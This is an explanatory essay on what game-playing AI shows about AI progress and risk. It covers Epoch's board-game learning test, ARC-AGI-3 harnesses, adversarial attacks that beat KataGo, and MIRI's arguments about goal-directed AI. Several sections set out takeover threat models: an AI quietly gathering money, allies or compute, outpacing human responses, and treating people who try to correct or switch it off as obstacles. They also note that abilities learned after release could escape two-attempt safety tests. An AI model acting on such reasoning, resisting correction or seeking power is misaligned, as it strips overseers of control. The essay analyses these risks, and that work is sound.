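Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, argues that learning an unfamiliar game is a reasonable proxy for learning on the job, since both require figuring something out from scratch. Its test uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game obscure enough that models probably haven't memorized how to play it well. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play the part used in the test. Players can complete up to 21 objectives.

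Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found that scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 attempts, far below an expert's score of 20 objectives. The models had the rulebook, could take notes, and were told that only the last 20% of their attempts would count.

Part of the trouble was tactical. Obstacles and hostile creatures cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and gets about 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 cards a round and gets 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 cards a round and got 7.7 rounds, so they had about half as many rounds as the expert to make progress each day.

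The models also explored too little. Players build their own deck before they start, and Epoch AI estimates that the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. Most attempts were set aside for learning, so a sensible player would have tried many kinds of deck, but the models kept reusing a few. Even a written strategy guide raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a later, more detailed guide helped more.

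To measure learning directly, Epoch AI began comparing models given ten attempts with models given two. Each score is the better of the last two attempts, so the difference shows how much the extra practice helped. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that this gain was zero or negative in the summer. By October, the gain was 5 objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 in one experimental setting, and 2 to 3 for other leading models.

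GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a staff page that summarizes one researcher's reports. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI then banned it because it let players bypass much of what the test should measure. The ban doesn't seem to have distorted comparisons with earlier models. Several of them had used the card without discovering its full potential, and their scores barely changed when Epoch AI removed it.

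Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that the newest models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, are the first to improve substantially over ten attempts. The human baseline is rough. It comes from 13 people, and Epoch AI measured their learning by comparing their last attempts with their first, which the participants knew wouldn't count. This may make people look like faster learners than they are.

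A model's parameters don't change while it plays, so it can retain what it learns only through its notes and the summaries it writes when its working memory fills up. An outside audit in July criticized this arrangement and found that models often left contradictions in their notes. Epoch AI accepts that the test probably understates how much models can learn. The improvement since then is all the more notable because it took ten attempts, whereas AlphaZero needed millions of games.

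Progress has been just as fast in *Slay the Spire*, a video game in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting through a tower. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the base difficulty. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that they win up to 20% of runs at the hardest setting. These results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar games, because *Slay the Spire* is popular and players have written a lot of advice about it. However, the cards and enemies vary from run to run, so a model can't win by replaying a memorized sequence of moves.

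### Games that don't explain their rules

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests agents on games without giving them the rules. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a list of available controls. It must work out what the objects are, what the controls do and how to complete a level. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with people who were also new to the game. A score of 100% means it finished every level at least as efficiently as the human standard.

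*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) reports that the best officially verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% in March 2026. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had raised it to 7.78%. Those scores understated what the models could do, because they depended heavily on the harness, the program that connects a model to the game and controls what the model sees and remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that a model's score tripled when the harness let it keep its earlier reasoning and summarize long histories.

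Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. In September, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a newer model could manage with a much simpler harness.

| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
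| GPT-5.6 Sol | Keeps reasoning and summaries | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema | Public | 95.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Official | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Keeps reasoning and summaries | Semi-private | 99.9% |

At its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. Astra kept notes on where objects were, what each control did and which steps to take next. In another harness, which let it run code, it wrote maze solvers, planners and search algorithms for individual games.

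Open models are not far behind. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard in December, using an open Qwen model on a single graphics processor with no internet access. The system ran short experiments and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out. It didn't train on the test games.

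Astra builds an explicit model of a new game and plans with it, which is almost the opposite of search-free chess. The ability that carries over to unfamiliar games is therefore mostly an ability to investigate and plan, so these results give a pessimist better evidence of general competence than the chess results do.

The games still meet several of the conditions that make chess easy to learn. ARC Prize notes that they have deterministic, closed-ended rules and goals and do "not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". The agent has to discover the rules, but a complete set exists, and the rules don't change in response to the agent learning them.

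### When a model improves its own harness

People designed Schema. If a model could design its own harness and improve it in ways that carried over to new tasks, it would depend much less on human engineers. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) tested this on ARC-AGI-3.

Each model started with a nearly empty code repository and wrote its own harness. It played five development games, studied the records and revised the harness, then did the same again. No one edited anything or gave advice between stages. The team tested every version on 20 other games whose results the model never saw. They did 27 independent runs, three for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort.

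The two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the development games but by only 2.80 on the held-out ones. The 95% interval for the held-out gain includes zero (−1.44 to 7.35), but the interval for the 5.62-point difference between the two gains does not (1.78 to 9.77). The two sets of games had produced nearly equal scores before the revisions, so the development games were probably not just easier. The models were partly fitting their harnesses to the games they had practised on.

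The revisions may have had a small benefit even though the interval includes zero, because the study, with 27 runs, could reliably detect only average changes of about 6.5 points or more. Individual results also varied widely. One run with GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 29 to 54 on the held-out games, while another, at a higher reasoning setting, fell from 44 to 22 after a revision that made each game much cheaper to play.

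The models were allowed to keep the old version, but all 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code. Lehmann and Vahdati calculated that if each run had used whichever version scored best on the development games, the held-out gain would have been 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. They chose this rule after seeing the held-out results, so it needs a new test, but the result suggests that the models were worse at judging their changes than at making them.

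With Claude Opus 5, harnesses that people helped design score 100 on the public games. The model's own harnesses, revised twice, averaged about 40 on the 20 held-out games. But GPT-6 Astra's self-built harnesses scored between 92.6 and 97.6, so this weakness may not last. Scores that high leave little room to measure further improvement on this benchmark.

These results give optimists a fair point, since even moving from five games to 20 others of the same kind lost most of the benefit. But the point holds only for revisions of this sort. Agents are quickly getting better at learning within a new environment, including outside games. *EdgeBench*, from Seed, the research arm of the Chinese company ByteDance, has agents work for at least 12 hours on each of 134 realistic tasks. It reports that agents' learning speed appears to double roughly every three months.

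Faster learning of this kind makes dangerous abilities harder to rule out. Epoch AI pointed out in July that a system that can learn while in use could acquire such abilities after its release, when the developer had finished testing it. In Epoch's own results at the time, no model learned from repeated play. Several models now do, and a safety test that gives them two attempts at a task could miss what they can do after ten.

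## From superhuman play to superhuman power in the world

Pessimists cite the speed with which AI overtook people at Go as well as the skill it reached. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. AI went from losing to professionals at Go to beating every human player within about two years. AlphaGo Zero then went from random moves to superhuman play in three days, without studying human games.
2. It did this with a simple, general learning method and fast hardware, neither of which is specific to Go.
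3. Human ability isn't a natural limit in other fields either, so AI will pass people there just as quickly and by just as wide a margin.
4. In the world, as in a game, the more skilful side wins.

If all four steps hold, AI will soon be able to outdo people at science, business and war, and to take power from them, though that leaves open whether it would try to.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and AlphaGo Zero

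Much of this reasoning comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He had debated the economist Robin Hanson over "foom", the idea that one AI system might improve so fast that it outgrows the rest of the world. Hanson expected AI's abilities to come mainly from accumulated knowledge and from specialized components that many companies would build and trade. On that view, a better basic design, or "architecture", would not put a single project very far ahead.

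Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson. The program used none of the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries, and it played better as a result. It had a simpler design than its predecessors and came from a single laboratory. It also never rewrote its own code, so very fast progress evidently doesn't require an AI that improves itself.

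The natural objection is that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. Yudkowsky answered that Go is just as closed for people, and they still needed centuries to learn it. Anyone who relies on the objection must therefore believe that the wider world contains vital facts that people learn from one another but that even a very fast AI could not pick up quickly. Yudkowsky proposed writing this belief down as an assumption on which the world's safety depends, and watching for evidence against it.

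Comparing centuries of human play with AlphaGo Zero's three days of training hides how much practice those days contained. One reader of the essay estimated that a serious player who plays two games a day for 60 years would play about 44,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million, equal to more than 100 such lifetimes. The same reader estimated that all human players together have played about 5 trillion games, but most of those games taught beginners things that other people already knew, so comparing the program with humanity as a whole overstates its efficiency. Compared with one strong player, AlphaGo Zero learned less from each game and played far more of them. Its speed is therefore a poor guide to fields where each trial takes months.

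Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more addition to the many simple tools that already beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Software that does many different things, he argued, usually combines simple tools in such complicated ways that managing the complexity becomes the main work. One more good tool is therefore little evidence of how simple a system could be if it had to match the abilities of a whole economy. Hanson also estimated that, at past rates of progress, AI with human-level ability across the economy might take centuries.

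One critic answered that AlphaGo Zero had done more than add a tool. Earlier game programs contained a lot of hand-written knowledge about the game, which the new design made unnecessary. If that kept happening in increasingly broad systems, it would count against Hanson. A reader who found Hanson more convincing agreed, and said that long-run data showing AI becoming more capable without becoming more complex would be a reason to change their view.

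Nine years later, the results of that test mostly favor Yudkowsky. GPT-6 Astra, a single general model, broke into a simulated company network, earned the most in a simulated vending business and learned unfamiliar video games faster than people did, without a separate hand-built component for each task. Some of the complexity Hanson had in mind has moved into the harnesses and training environments that developers build for such models, but these amount to far less than a separate industry for each skill.

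Hanson's forecast of centuries now looks badly wrong. He extrapolated from past rates of progress, and those rates changed. AI agents still can't run every part of an economy, but they have progressed too far since 2017 for that forecast to be reasonable.

Hanson's view has held up better on the original question of whether one system would leave everyone else behind. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of the same famous conjecture on the same day, and models that anyone can download are some distance behind. This is only somewhat reassuring, because several AI systems could surpass people together without any one of them leaving the others behind.

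### Whether human ability is a ceiling

MIRI's *The Problem* gives the fullest statement of the claim that AI won't stop at the human level. MIRI points out that in Go, AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals. Within about a year, it went from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one against the best.

The rest of MIRI's case compares computers with human brains. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Developers may be able to give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains. Developers can also redesign a digital system quickly, and an AI that helps with one redesign may speed up the next. MIRI concludes that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists and engineers.

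This is a convincing argument that better minds than ours are possible, since it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped exactly at the limit. But a ceiling can also come from the task. A child who knows tic-tac-toe well can draw against any computer, because the game leaves no room for extra intelligence to help. Chess leaves a great deal of room and Go perhaps more, while picking next week's lottery numbers leaves none. So even without a ceiling on minds, how far a better mind could outperform people at diplomacy or running a company depends on how much room those tasks leave.

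AI also doesn't always pass through the human range as quickly as it did in Go. Chess programs took about thirty years to get from club level in the late 1960s to beating the world champion in 1997. Even then, people were still useful for a while. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, note that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess engine consistently beat engines playing alone.

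MIRI expects weaker AIs to show "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills", not to gain every skill at once, and this describes AI in 2026 well. The claim that AI can pass people everywhere is well supported, but it doesn't follow that AI will do so as it did in Go. How quickly AI passes people, and by how much, depends on the task, and Go was unusually favourable to a fast and large lead.

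### Lee's case for knowledge over computing power

Journalist Timothy B. Lee, who doubts that simulation can replace real experience, made a broader case against fears of AI takeover in his 2023 Understanding AI article *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. He argues that chess misled people because more computing power and better algorithms always make a chess program stronger, whereas knowledge matters at least as much for inventing a technology or running an organization.

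Lee imagined a physics student who reaches the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks. Reading another 180 would not make her superhuman, since they mostly repeat what she knows. In the same way, Lee expected AI's performance on many tasks to plateau around human level once it had absorbed what people know. Going further takes trial and error. Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials while looking for a good light-bulb filament, and he could not have avoided those tests by thinking harder.

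Lee also argued that knowledge doesn't transfer the way computing power does. Knowing a lot about French literature won't help an AI design rockets, and rocket companies keep much of what they know to themselves. Lee therefore predicted many AIs with different strengths, and no single system good enough at everything to take over. He accepted that AI might eventually surpass people at almost every cognitive task, but he disagreed with the pessimists about how quickly this would happen and how concentrated the resulting power would be.

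Lee was criticizing *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. When Lee interviewed him, Bostrom answered that a designer who doesn't know some physical quantity exactly can measure it, but a smarter designer might find a design that works whatever the quantity is. He compared this to Lego bricks, which click into place without any measuring.

Choosing a design that tolerates errors could reduce the number of attempts needed. If each attempt independently has a probability p of working, success takes 1/p attempts on average. A fragile design with a 2% chance therefore takes 50 attempts, while a tolerant one with an 80% chance takes 1.25. Engineers do something similar when they build a bridge much stronger than their calculations require. But someone has to know which designs are tolerant, and that knowledge usually comes from earlier tests. Bostrom's answer also works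 better for molecules than for people, who may change their behaviour to defeat the design. It shows that intelligence can replace some trials, but not how many.

Lee's plateau has not appeared in mathematics, where AI has proved major conjectures that no person had proved. The analogy to the physics student fails because she might get past the frontier by thinking more, if she could reliably check her conclusions, even though more textbooks would not get her there. Mathematicians need no new facts about the world, and a proof checker can catch every mistake. The premise that progress beyond human knowledge requires experiments is therefore false for such problems.

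Lee's position has held up better for work that depends on outside facts. AI-run shops have mostly lost money, and models are still poor at choosing which research to do. But these weak results don't confirm Lee's prediction that performance would stop rising near the human level. The AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's office was below that level and improving, and nobody yet knows where the improvement will stop.

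The prediction that there would be many specialized AIs has turned out to be the least accurate. Private knowledge may still give rocket companies an advantage in designing rockets, but it hasn't kept general models from becoming good at a very wide range of work.

### Long plans in a noisy world

Barak and Edelman, both computer scientists, accept more of the pessimists' case than Lee does. Writing when GPT-3 was still a leading model, they expected AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking and at least parts of science, but they doubted that superior intelligence would help much with plans that unfold over years.

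Their main example is weather forecasting. A sophisticated model easily beats a simple one for the next few days. The advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead, until neither does better than quoting the average for the season. The reason is that small errors grow. If an error doubles every d days, a forecast that starts with error e becomes useless, with error E, after

T = d · log₂(E / e)

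days. Suppose errors double every two days. A forecaster whose starting error is 1,000 times smaller gains about ten doublings, or 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20. Huge gains in skill buy the same modest extension each time.

Barak and Edelman think business and politics behave like this, although they use "chaotic" loosely and don't measure how fast errors grow there. They add that if each step of a plan has some chance of ending in failure, the chance of reaching the reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1% chance of failure per step, 37% of attempts survive 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 survives 1,000 steps. A system trained on rewards would then rarely receive one to learn from.

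Barak and Edelman also cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.2 for doctors, who earned about a third as much. They argue that if information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. But scores in the same data rise with company size, from 0.4 above average for heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 for those with 25 to 249, which may count against their argument. We also can't infer much from differences among people about a system well outside the human range.

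Barak and Edelman therefore envision a future in which an "AI engineer" is far more useful than an "AI CEO". They expect a firm run entirely by AI to have little or no advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers. Likewise, they expect that in a conflict, a hostile AI with long-term goals would face people who have powerful AI tools of their own, not the unaided people of today.

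The claim about forecasting is probably right, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion. A side can win without seeing far ahead if it notices changes and adjusts to them faster than its opponent. One commenter on the essay also points out that Barak and Edelman have to rule out every long-range strategy that would give an AI a large advantage, since the AI needs only one.

The weakest premise is that people will have AI tools as good as the hostile system's and be able to trust them. This may prove true, but it is an assumption about who controls the technology, and nothing about chaos or forecasting supports it.

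Barak and Edelman's division between short and long tasks fits 2026 fairly well. The most impressive results are on problems that somebody can score within hours or days, and the weakest include attempts to run real shops. But the shops failed because the agents priced badly and gave in to customers, which a more capable or more stubborn agent could avoid, not because the future was too chaotic to predict. The essay's view of reinforcement learning has also dated. They wrote that the most exciting advances in deep learning had not come from reinforcement learning, which had done little outside games. Developers now use it heavily to train general models in mathematics and programming.

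### How an amateur-level program beats KataGo

Some optimists argue that if ordinary people can exploit weaknesses in superhuman game-playing AIs, superhuman AI in general may be more fragile than it looks, and people could defeat a dangerous system by finding its weak spot.

The best evidence comes from KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat it. The attacking program played repeatedly against frozen versions of KataGo, starting with weak early ones, rather than against itself, and learned only from its own moves. During its searches, it could also use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's next move.

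The first successful attack exploited the way Go games end. A game finishes when both players pass, and the attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on the official count. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo's network without search. After the team barred KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

So the team trained a second attacker, which found a deeper flaw. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo's network playing without search. It also won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any person in normal play.

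More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour each time on good home hardware. The attacker never became good at Go, and human amateurs beat it easily.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned it from the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional should almost never lose.

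### Three attempts to repair it

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The simplest, which KataGo's developers had already tried, was to start some practice games from positions that occur during the attack. In the second, an attacker and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. For the third, the team trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's, in case the weakness came from the design of KataGo's network.

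After each defence, the researchers trained new attackers.

| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions (December 2023 version) | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on attack positions (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Long ring, by an attacker from outside the race | 512 | 81% |
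| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by the race's last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

In the first attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture a stone because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its input marked every move the rule forbids, so missing information did not cause the mistake.

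Despite these percentages, the defences were of some use. The outside attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions a move won only 4% at 4,096. The defended programs also dealt well with attacks they had already seen. After each round of the arms race, KataGo soon beat the previous attacker more than 95% of the time. But it learned to stop only particular rings, whereas human players quickly learn to stop rings in general.

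The two-stone attack took only 6% as much computing power as training its target, and the outside attacker took less than 5%. Within the arms race, though, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, if researchers find a way to produce them with less computing power. Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, they suspect that self-play causes it. A program that trains only against itself may never encounter the strategy that would expose its mistake.

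### What a blind spot is worth in a fight

KataGo's creator, David Wu, gave the fairest description in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, calling strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". The attacks show that a superhuman player can have weaknesses a person could exploit, but not that people would find a dangerous AI's weaknesses in time.

Wang and colleagues trained the ring attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo, which they could lose to as many times as they liked. The training took over 2,200 GPU-days. People in a real conflict might not have a copy of the system they want to beat, or a chance to try again after losing. They could instead look for a weakness in a similar system and hope the other one shares it. The researcher who learned the ring attack by hand also used it to beat another Go program, Leela Zero, and other players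 have used it against several more. But this worked because the programs had learned Go in similar ways, and an attacker can't count on that similarity in other systems.

The optimists' argument therefore fails because it assumes that the weak spot will be available when people need it. The fragility is also dangerous in itself, since people would rely on AI to defend networks or detect attacks. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, told Scientific American that the work is some of the strongest evidence so far "that making advanced models robustly behave as desired is hard".

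Pessimists also reply with an example from chess. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a fortress, a position in which one side has extra pieces but no way to break through. Someone who has just learned the rules can see that the game is a draw. Stockfish rates the side with more pieces as clearly winning until its search reaches the draw that the rules declare after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. Leela makes the same mistake. Stockfish still beats every human player, so by analogy an AI could have obvious gaps and still defeat us.

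The analogy is sound as far as it goes, but it matters why Stockfish can win despite its blind spot. Fortresses are rare, and a human opponent is usually losing long before one could arise. One commenter explains that Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it wins more games in tests against earlier versions, and that detecting fortresses hasn't been worth the extra complexity. KataGo's ring is different because an opponent can create it in game after game. A gap in an AI's abilities therefore gives people an advantage only if they can force situations that expose it.

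### Playing a better opponent with extra pieces

Chess and Go start nearly even, so the stronger player wins. In a conflict with an AI system, people would start with almost all the factories, weapons and money, which raises the question of how much skill that head start could offset.

Chess players of different strengths can even out a game by removing some of the stronger player's pieces. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, an amateur used this handicap to test how much help an ordinary player needs against the chess engine Stockfish 14. The amateur estimated their rating at about 1100 on the international federation's scale, which gives them a roughly one-in-a-million chance in an even game.

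With Stockfish missing its queen, the amateur lost only one game in ten. The amateur avoided big mistakes and exchanged pieces whenever possible, since an extra queen matters more when few other pieces remain. With Stockfish missing two bishops, the amateur won about half the games. With Stockfish missing only a rook, the amateur lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one, and took another 30 to win one. So a large enough head start beat far greater skill, and the amateur suggested that the same might be true against an AI that people caught early.

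Readers found a serious flaw. Stockfish assumes its opponent will always find the best reply, so it avoids traps that a perfect player would see through. A human master who is behind instead makes the game as confusing as possible. Stockfish's developers had also tuned it for even games.

Leela's developers have since trained networks specifically for playing with missing pieces, and the results are very different. In early 2025, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimated, as quoted by a reader, that a person needed an online blitz rating of about 2550 to break even against Leela without its queen. The amateur's online blitz rating was 1200. Part of the difference in results is because people do worse in fast games.

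Human players had more time in a November 2025 tournament. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports on 31 games in which Leela started without a rook. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166 and 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move. Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, with up to 12 games running at once, and won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Every player who beat it had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish.

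We can learn little from the number of missing pieces alone. Leela did far better than Stockfish at a material disadvantage because its training had prepared it for opponents who make mistakes. Whether a resource advantage would protect people from an AI likewise depends on how well the AI understands people, as well as how clever it is.

The best human players need less help, at least in Go. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo with two extra stones. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values that head start at about 17 points. Shin lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that most experts had thought even one win would be a good result for Shin.

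Shin won without the ring trick. Like the amateur who exchanged pieces, Shin kept the game simple, avoiding fights and protecting the lead. The conditions also helped Shin, who had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't think during Shin's turns. One reader of the chess experiment had thought KataGo could give the best players three or four stones and still have an even chance. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but this result suggests it is smaller than that. Such a small gap is surprising in a game that pessimists use as their main example of AI leaving people far behind.

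The results from uneven games undermine the last step of the pessimists' argument, that the more skilful side wins. Starting resources also matter, and a modest head start can be enough to beat a superhuman player. But optimists can't assume that people's head start is big enough. Leela has to play with the pieces it gets and wait for its turn. An AI system outside a game might act thousands of times while people were deciding on one response. It could also avoid open conflict until it had gained money, allies or access to more computers, as a person in a weak position would.

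People can change the rules when they are losing, for example by cutting off an AI's computing power. Nobody knows how large an advantage all this gives them. It is unlikely to stay constant, because companies and governments give AI agents more money, computer access and responsibility each year.

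## From playing to win to wanting to win

An AI that could take power from people might never try to, so risk pessimists need a separate reason to expect a very capable system to pursue an aim of its own and keep pursuing it when people object. As part of that reason, MIRI's *The Problem* presents the chess engine Stockfish as an existing system with goal-oriented behaviour. MIRI expects an AI smarter than people to behave the same way in the wider world.

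### What MIRI sees in Stockfish

MIRI calls a system "goal-oriented" if it persistently changes the world in ways that produce a specific long-term outcome, whether or not it has anything like desires or feelings. Stockfish pursues a fixed end, and nothing an opponent does will make it go easy out of mercy or fairness. But its means are flexible. It finds a new plan as soon as the opponent blocks the old one, and it plans ahead for obstacles that haven't yet appeared.

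Only the planning in MIRI's description depends on search. Leela's network still steers towards a win and adapts to the opponent's moves when it plays without search, so the description mostly fits search-free players too.

From there the argument runs as follows:

1. Long, complicated projects in a world full of surprises require a system that adapts to obstacles and doesn't get distracted.
2. Companies want AI that can carry out such projects, and they are trying to build it.
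3. A system that gets around every obstacle to its goal will treat people as obstacles when they interfere with its work, try to change its goal or try to switch it off.
4. Money, influence and computers help with almost any goal, so the system will also compete with people for those.

MIRI accepts that goal-oriented behaviour isn't sufficient for superintelligence, because Stockfish would then be superintelligent, but considers it very close to necessary.

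Stockfish illustrates the first step well but not the third, because the only obstacles it deals with are chess moves. It quits at once when its user sends the quit command.

### Wanting as a pattern of behaviour

Nate Soares of MIRI made the general argument in 2023. AI was then poor at long tasks, such as writing a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing, and showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares claimed that these were more or less the same fact. To finish long tasks reliably, a system must keep returning to the same target after setbacks instead of drifting towards new ones, and from the outside that looks like wanting.

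*Learning to Want*, part of the online material for a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, uses "want" in this behavioural sense and makes no claim about feelings. Soares illustrated this sense with an example adapted from Yudkowsky. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might reasonably start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

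On this definition, the more kinds of obstacles a system overcomes to reach a particular outcome, the more it wants that outcome. Soares counted chess programs as showing a limited type of wanting because they reach checkmate against many different replies.

One reader answered with a dilemma based on the fact that a chess program does nothing if someone tips over the board or swaps two pieces during a game. If we say the program wants to win anyway, then knowing that a system "wants" something does little to help us predict what it will do in the real world. If we say it doesn't want to win, then a system can make excellent long plans without wanting anything.

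Chess presents only one kind of obstacle, while building a power plant presents many kinds that nobody listed beforehand. A system that can finish the power plant plausibly has to be persistent in a much broader way than one that wins at chess. If so, chess is a poor example of the kind of wanting that matters.

Soares also claimed, with less argument, that an AI that is good at long tasks must pursue some target persistently, but not necessarily the one its developers trained it on. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, but people came to want food, warmth and admiration, which used to lead to descendants, and later they invented contraception. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is a very small example of the same mismatch.

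### The case that chess programs have no goals

*Chess bots do not have goals*, a forum post written partly in reply to MIRI, denies that a chess program is trying to win. After training, the program gets no reward for winning. It doesn't make illegal moves, object when its opponent makes them, or look for more games to win. The post argues that more training would not change this, because training doesn't reward such actions and any part of the network that dealt with the world beyond the board would be wasted capacity.

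The post's claim that chess programs don't lure weaker opponents into mistakes is too sweeping, because the Leela networks trained for games with missing pieces do this. These networks still fit the post's main point, since they learned to do what their training rewarded.

Many goals would lead a player to choose the same legal moves, and only a few of them amount to trying to win by any available means. Training on legal moves cannot select those few.

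A MIRI staff member who had worked on *The Problem* replied to the post and conceded that they had never heard anyone at MIRI say a chess program would become dangerous with enough training. On this view, chess programs are safe because they can do so little, whether or not they pursue goals. A developer could list every possible output in advance and check that none would hurt anyone.

AlphaZero's chess network chooses from 4,672 encoded moves. A language model that picks from 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) can write 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, different ten-token commands, too many for anyone to check them all.

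Still, the danger depends more on what a system's outputs can change than on how many it has. A controller with only two outputs, one of which opens a dam, could kill thousands of people. A chess network has far more outputs, but they are safe because they only change a chess position. The post's author also came to reject the counting argument, though for another reason. They think the narrowness of the training is what matters, and predict that a language model trained to play chess would become good at it without acquiring any desire to win.

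The staff member also said that the chess example had a modest purpose. Chess programs disprove two claims that members of the public often make, that AI will never beat people at thinking and that it will never pursue one end consistently over a long time. If a system can do these things in a game with a certain number of variables, they might be possible with 100 times as many.

That is a sound use of the example, but *The Problem* also makes the stronger claim that smarter-than-human AI will very likely pursue particular targets whatever gets in the way. An existence proof can't show that something is likely, so this claim rests entirely on MIRI's reasoning about long tasks, which the existence of chess programs neither strengthens nor weakens.

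Part of the dispute is about what it means for a system to have a goal. The post's author would say that a system has a goal only if a simple description predicts its behaviour generally. "Trying to win" predicts a chess program's moves very well, but it doesn't predict that the program ignores all ways to win other than through its moves. The author also considers a looser definition, under which a system has a goal if it moves towards some outcome more than away from it. Advanced AI would almost certainly have goals in that sense, but knowing this would tell us little about its long-run behaviour.

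### Adapting to a request and resisting correction

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, objected to inferring that an AI has dangerous wants from its ability to carry out long tasks. A system might be very good at identifying which action would produce the most of some outcome X. Christiano suggested testing whether the system itself wants X by asking it how to produce the most of Y instead. If it answers equally well, it has a general skill at working out what actions lead to, and the goal came from the question.

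In symbols, such a system chooses its action as

a = f(s, g)

where s is the situation and g is the goal that someone requested. When the person changes g, the system starts working towards the new goal. The system that pessimists fear chooses

a = f(s)

with a goal fixed somewhere inside f. If a person asks this system to change its goal, the request is just one more feature of s, and the system may work around it. Both systems could overcome obstacles for months and finish a large project. Only the one with the fixed goal has a reason to resist correction.

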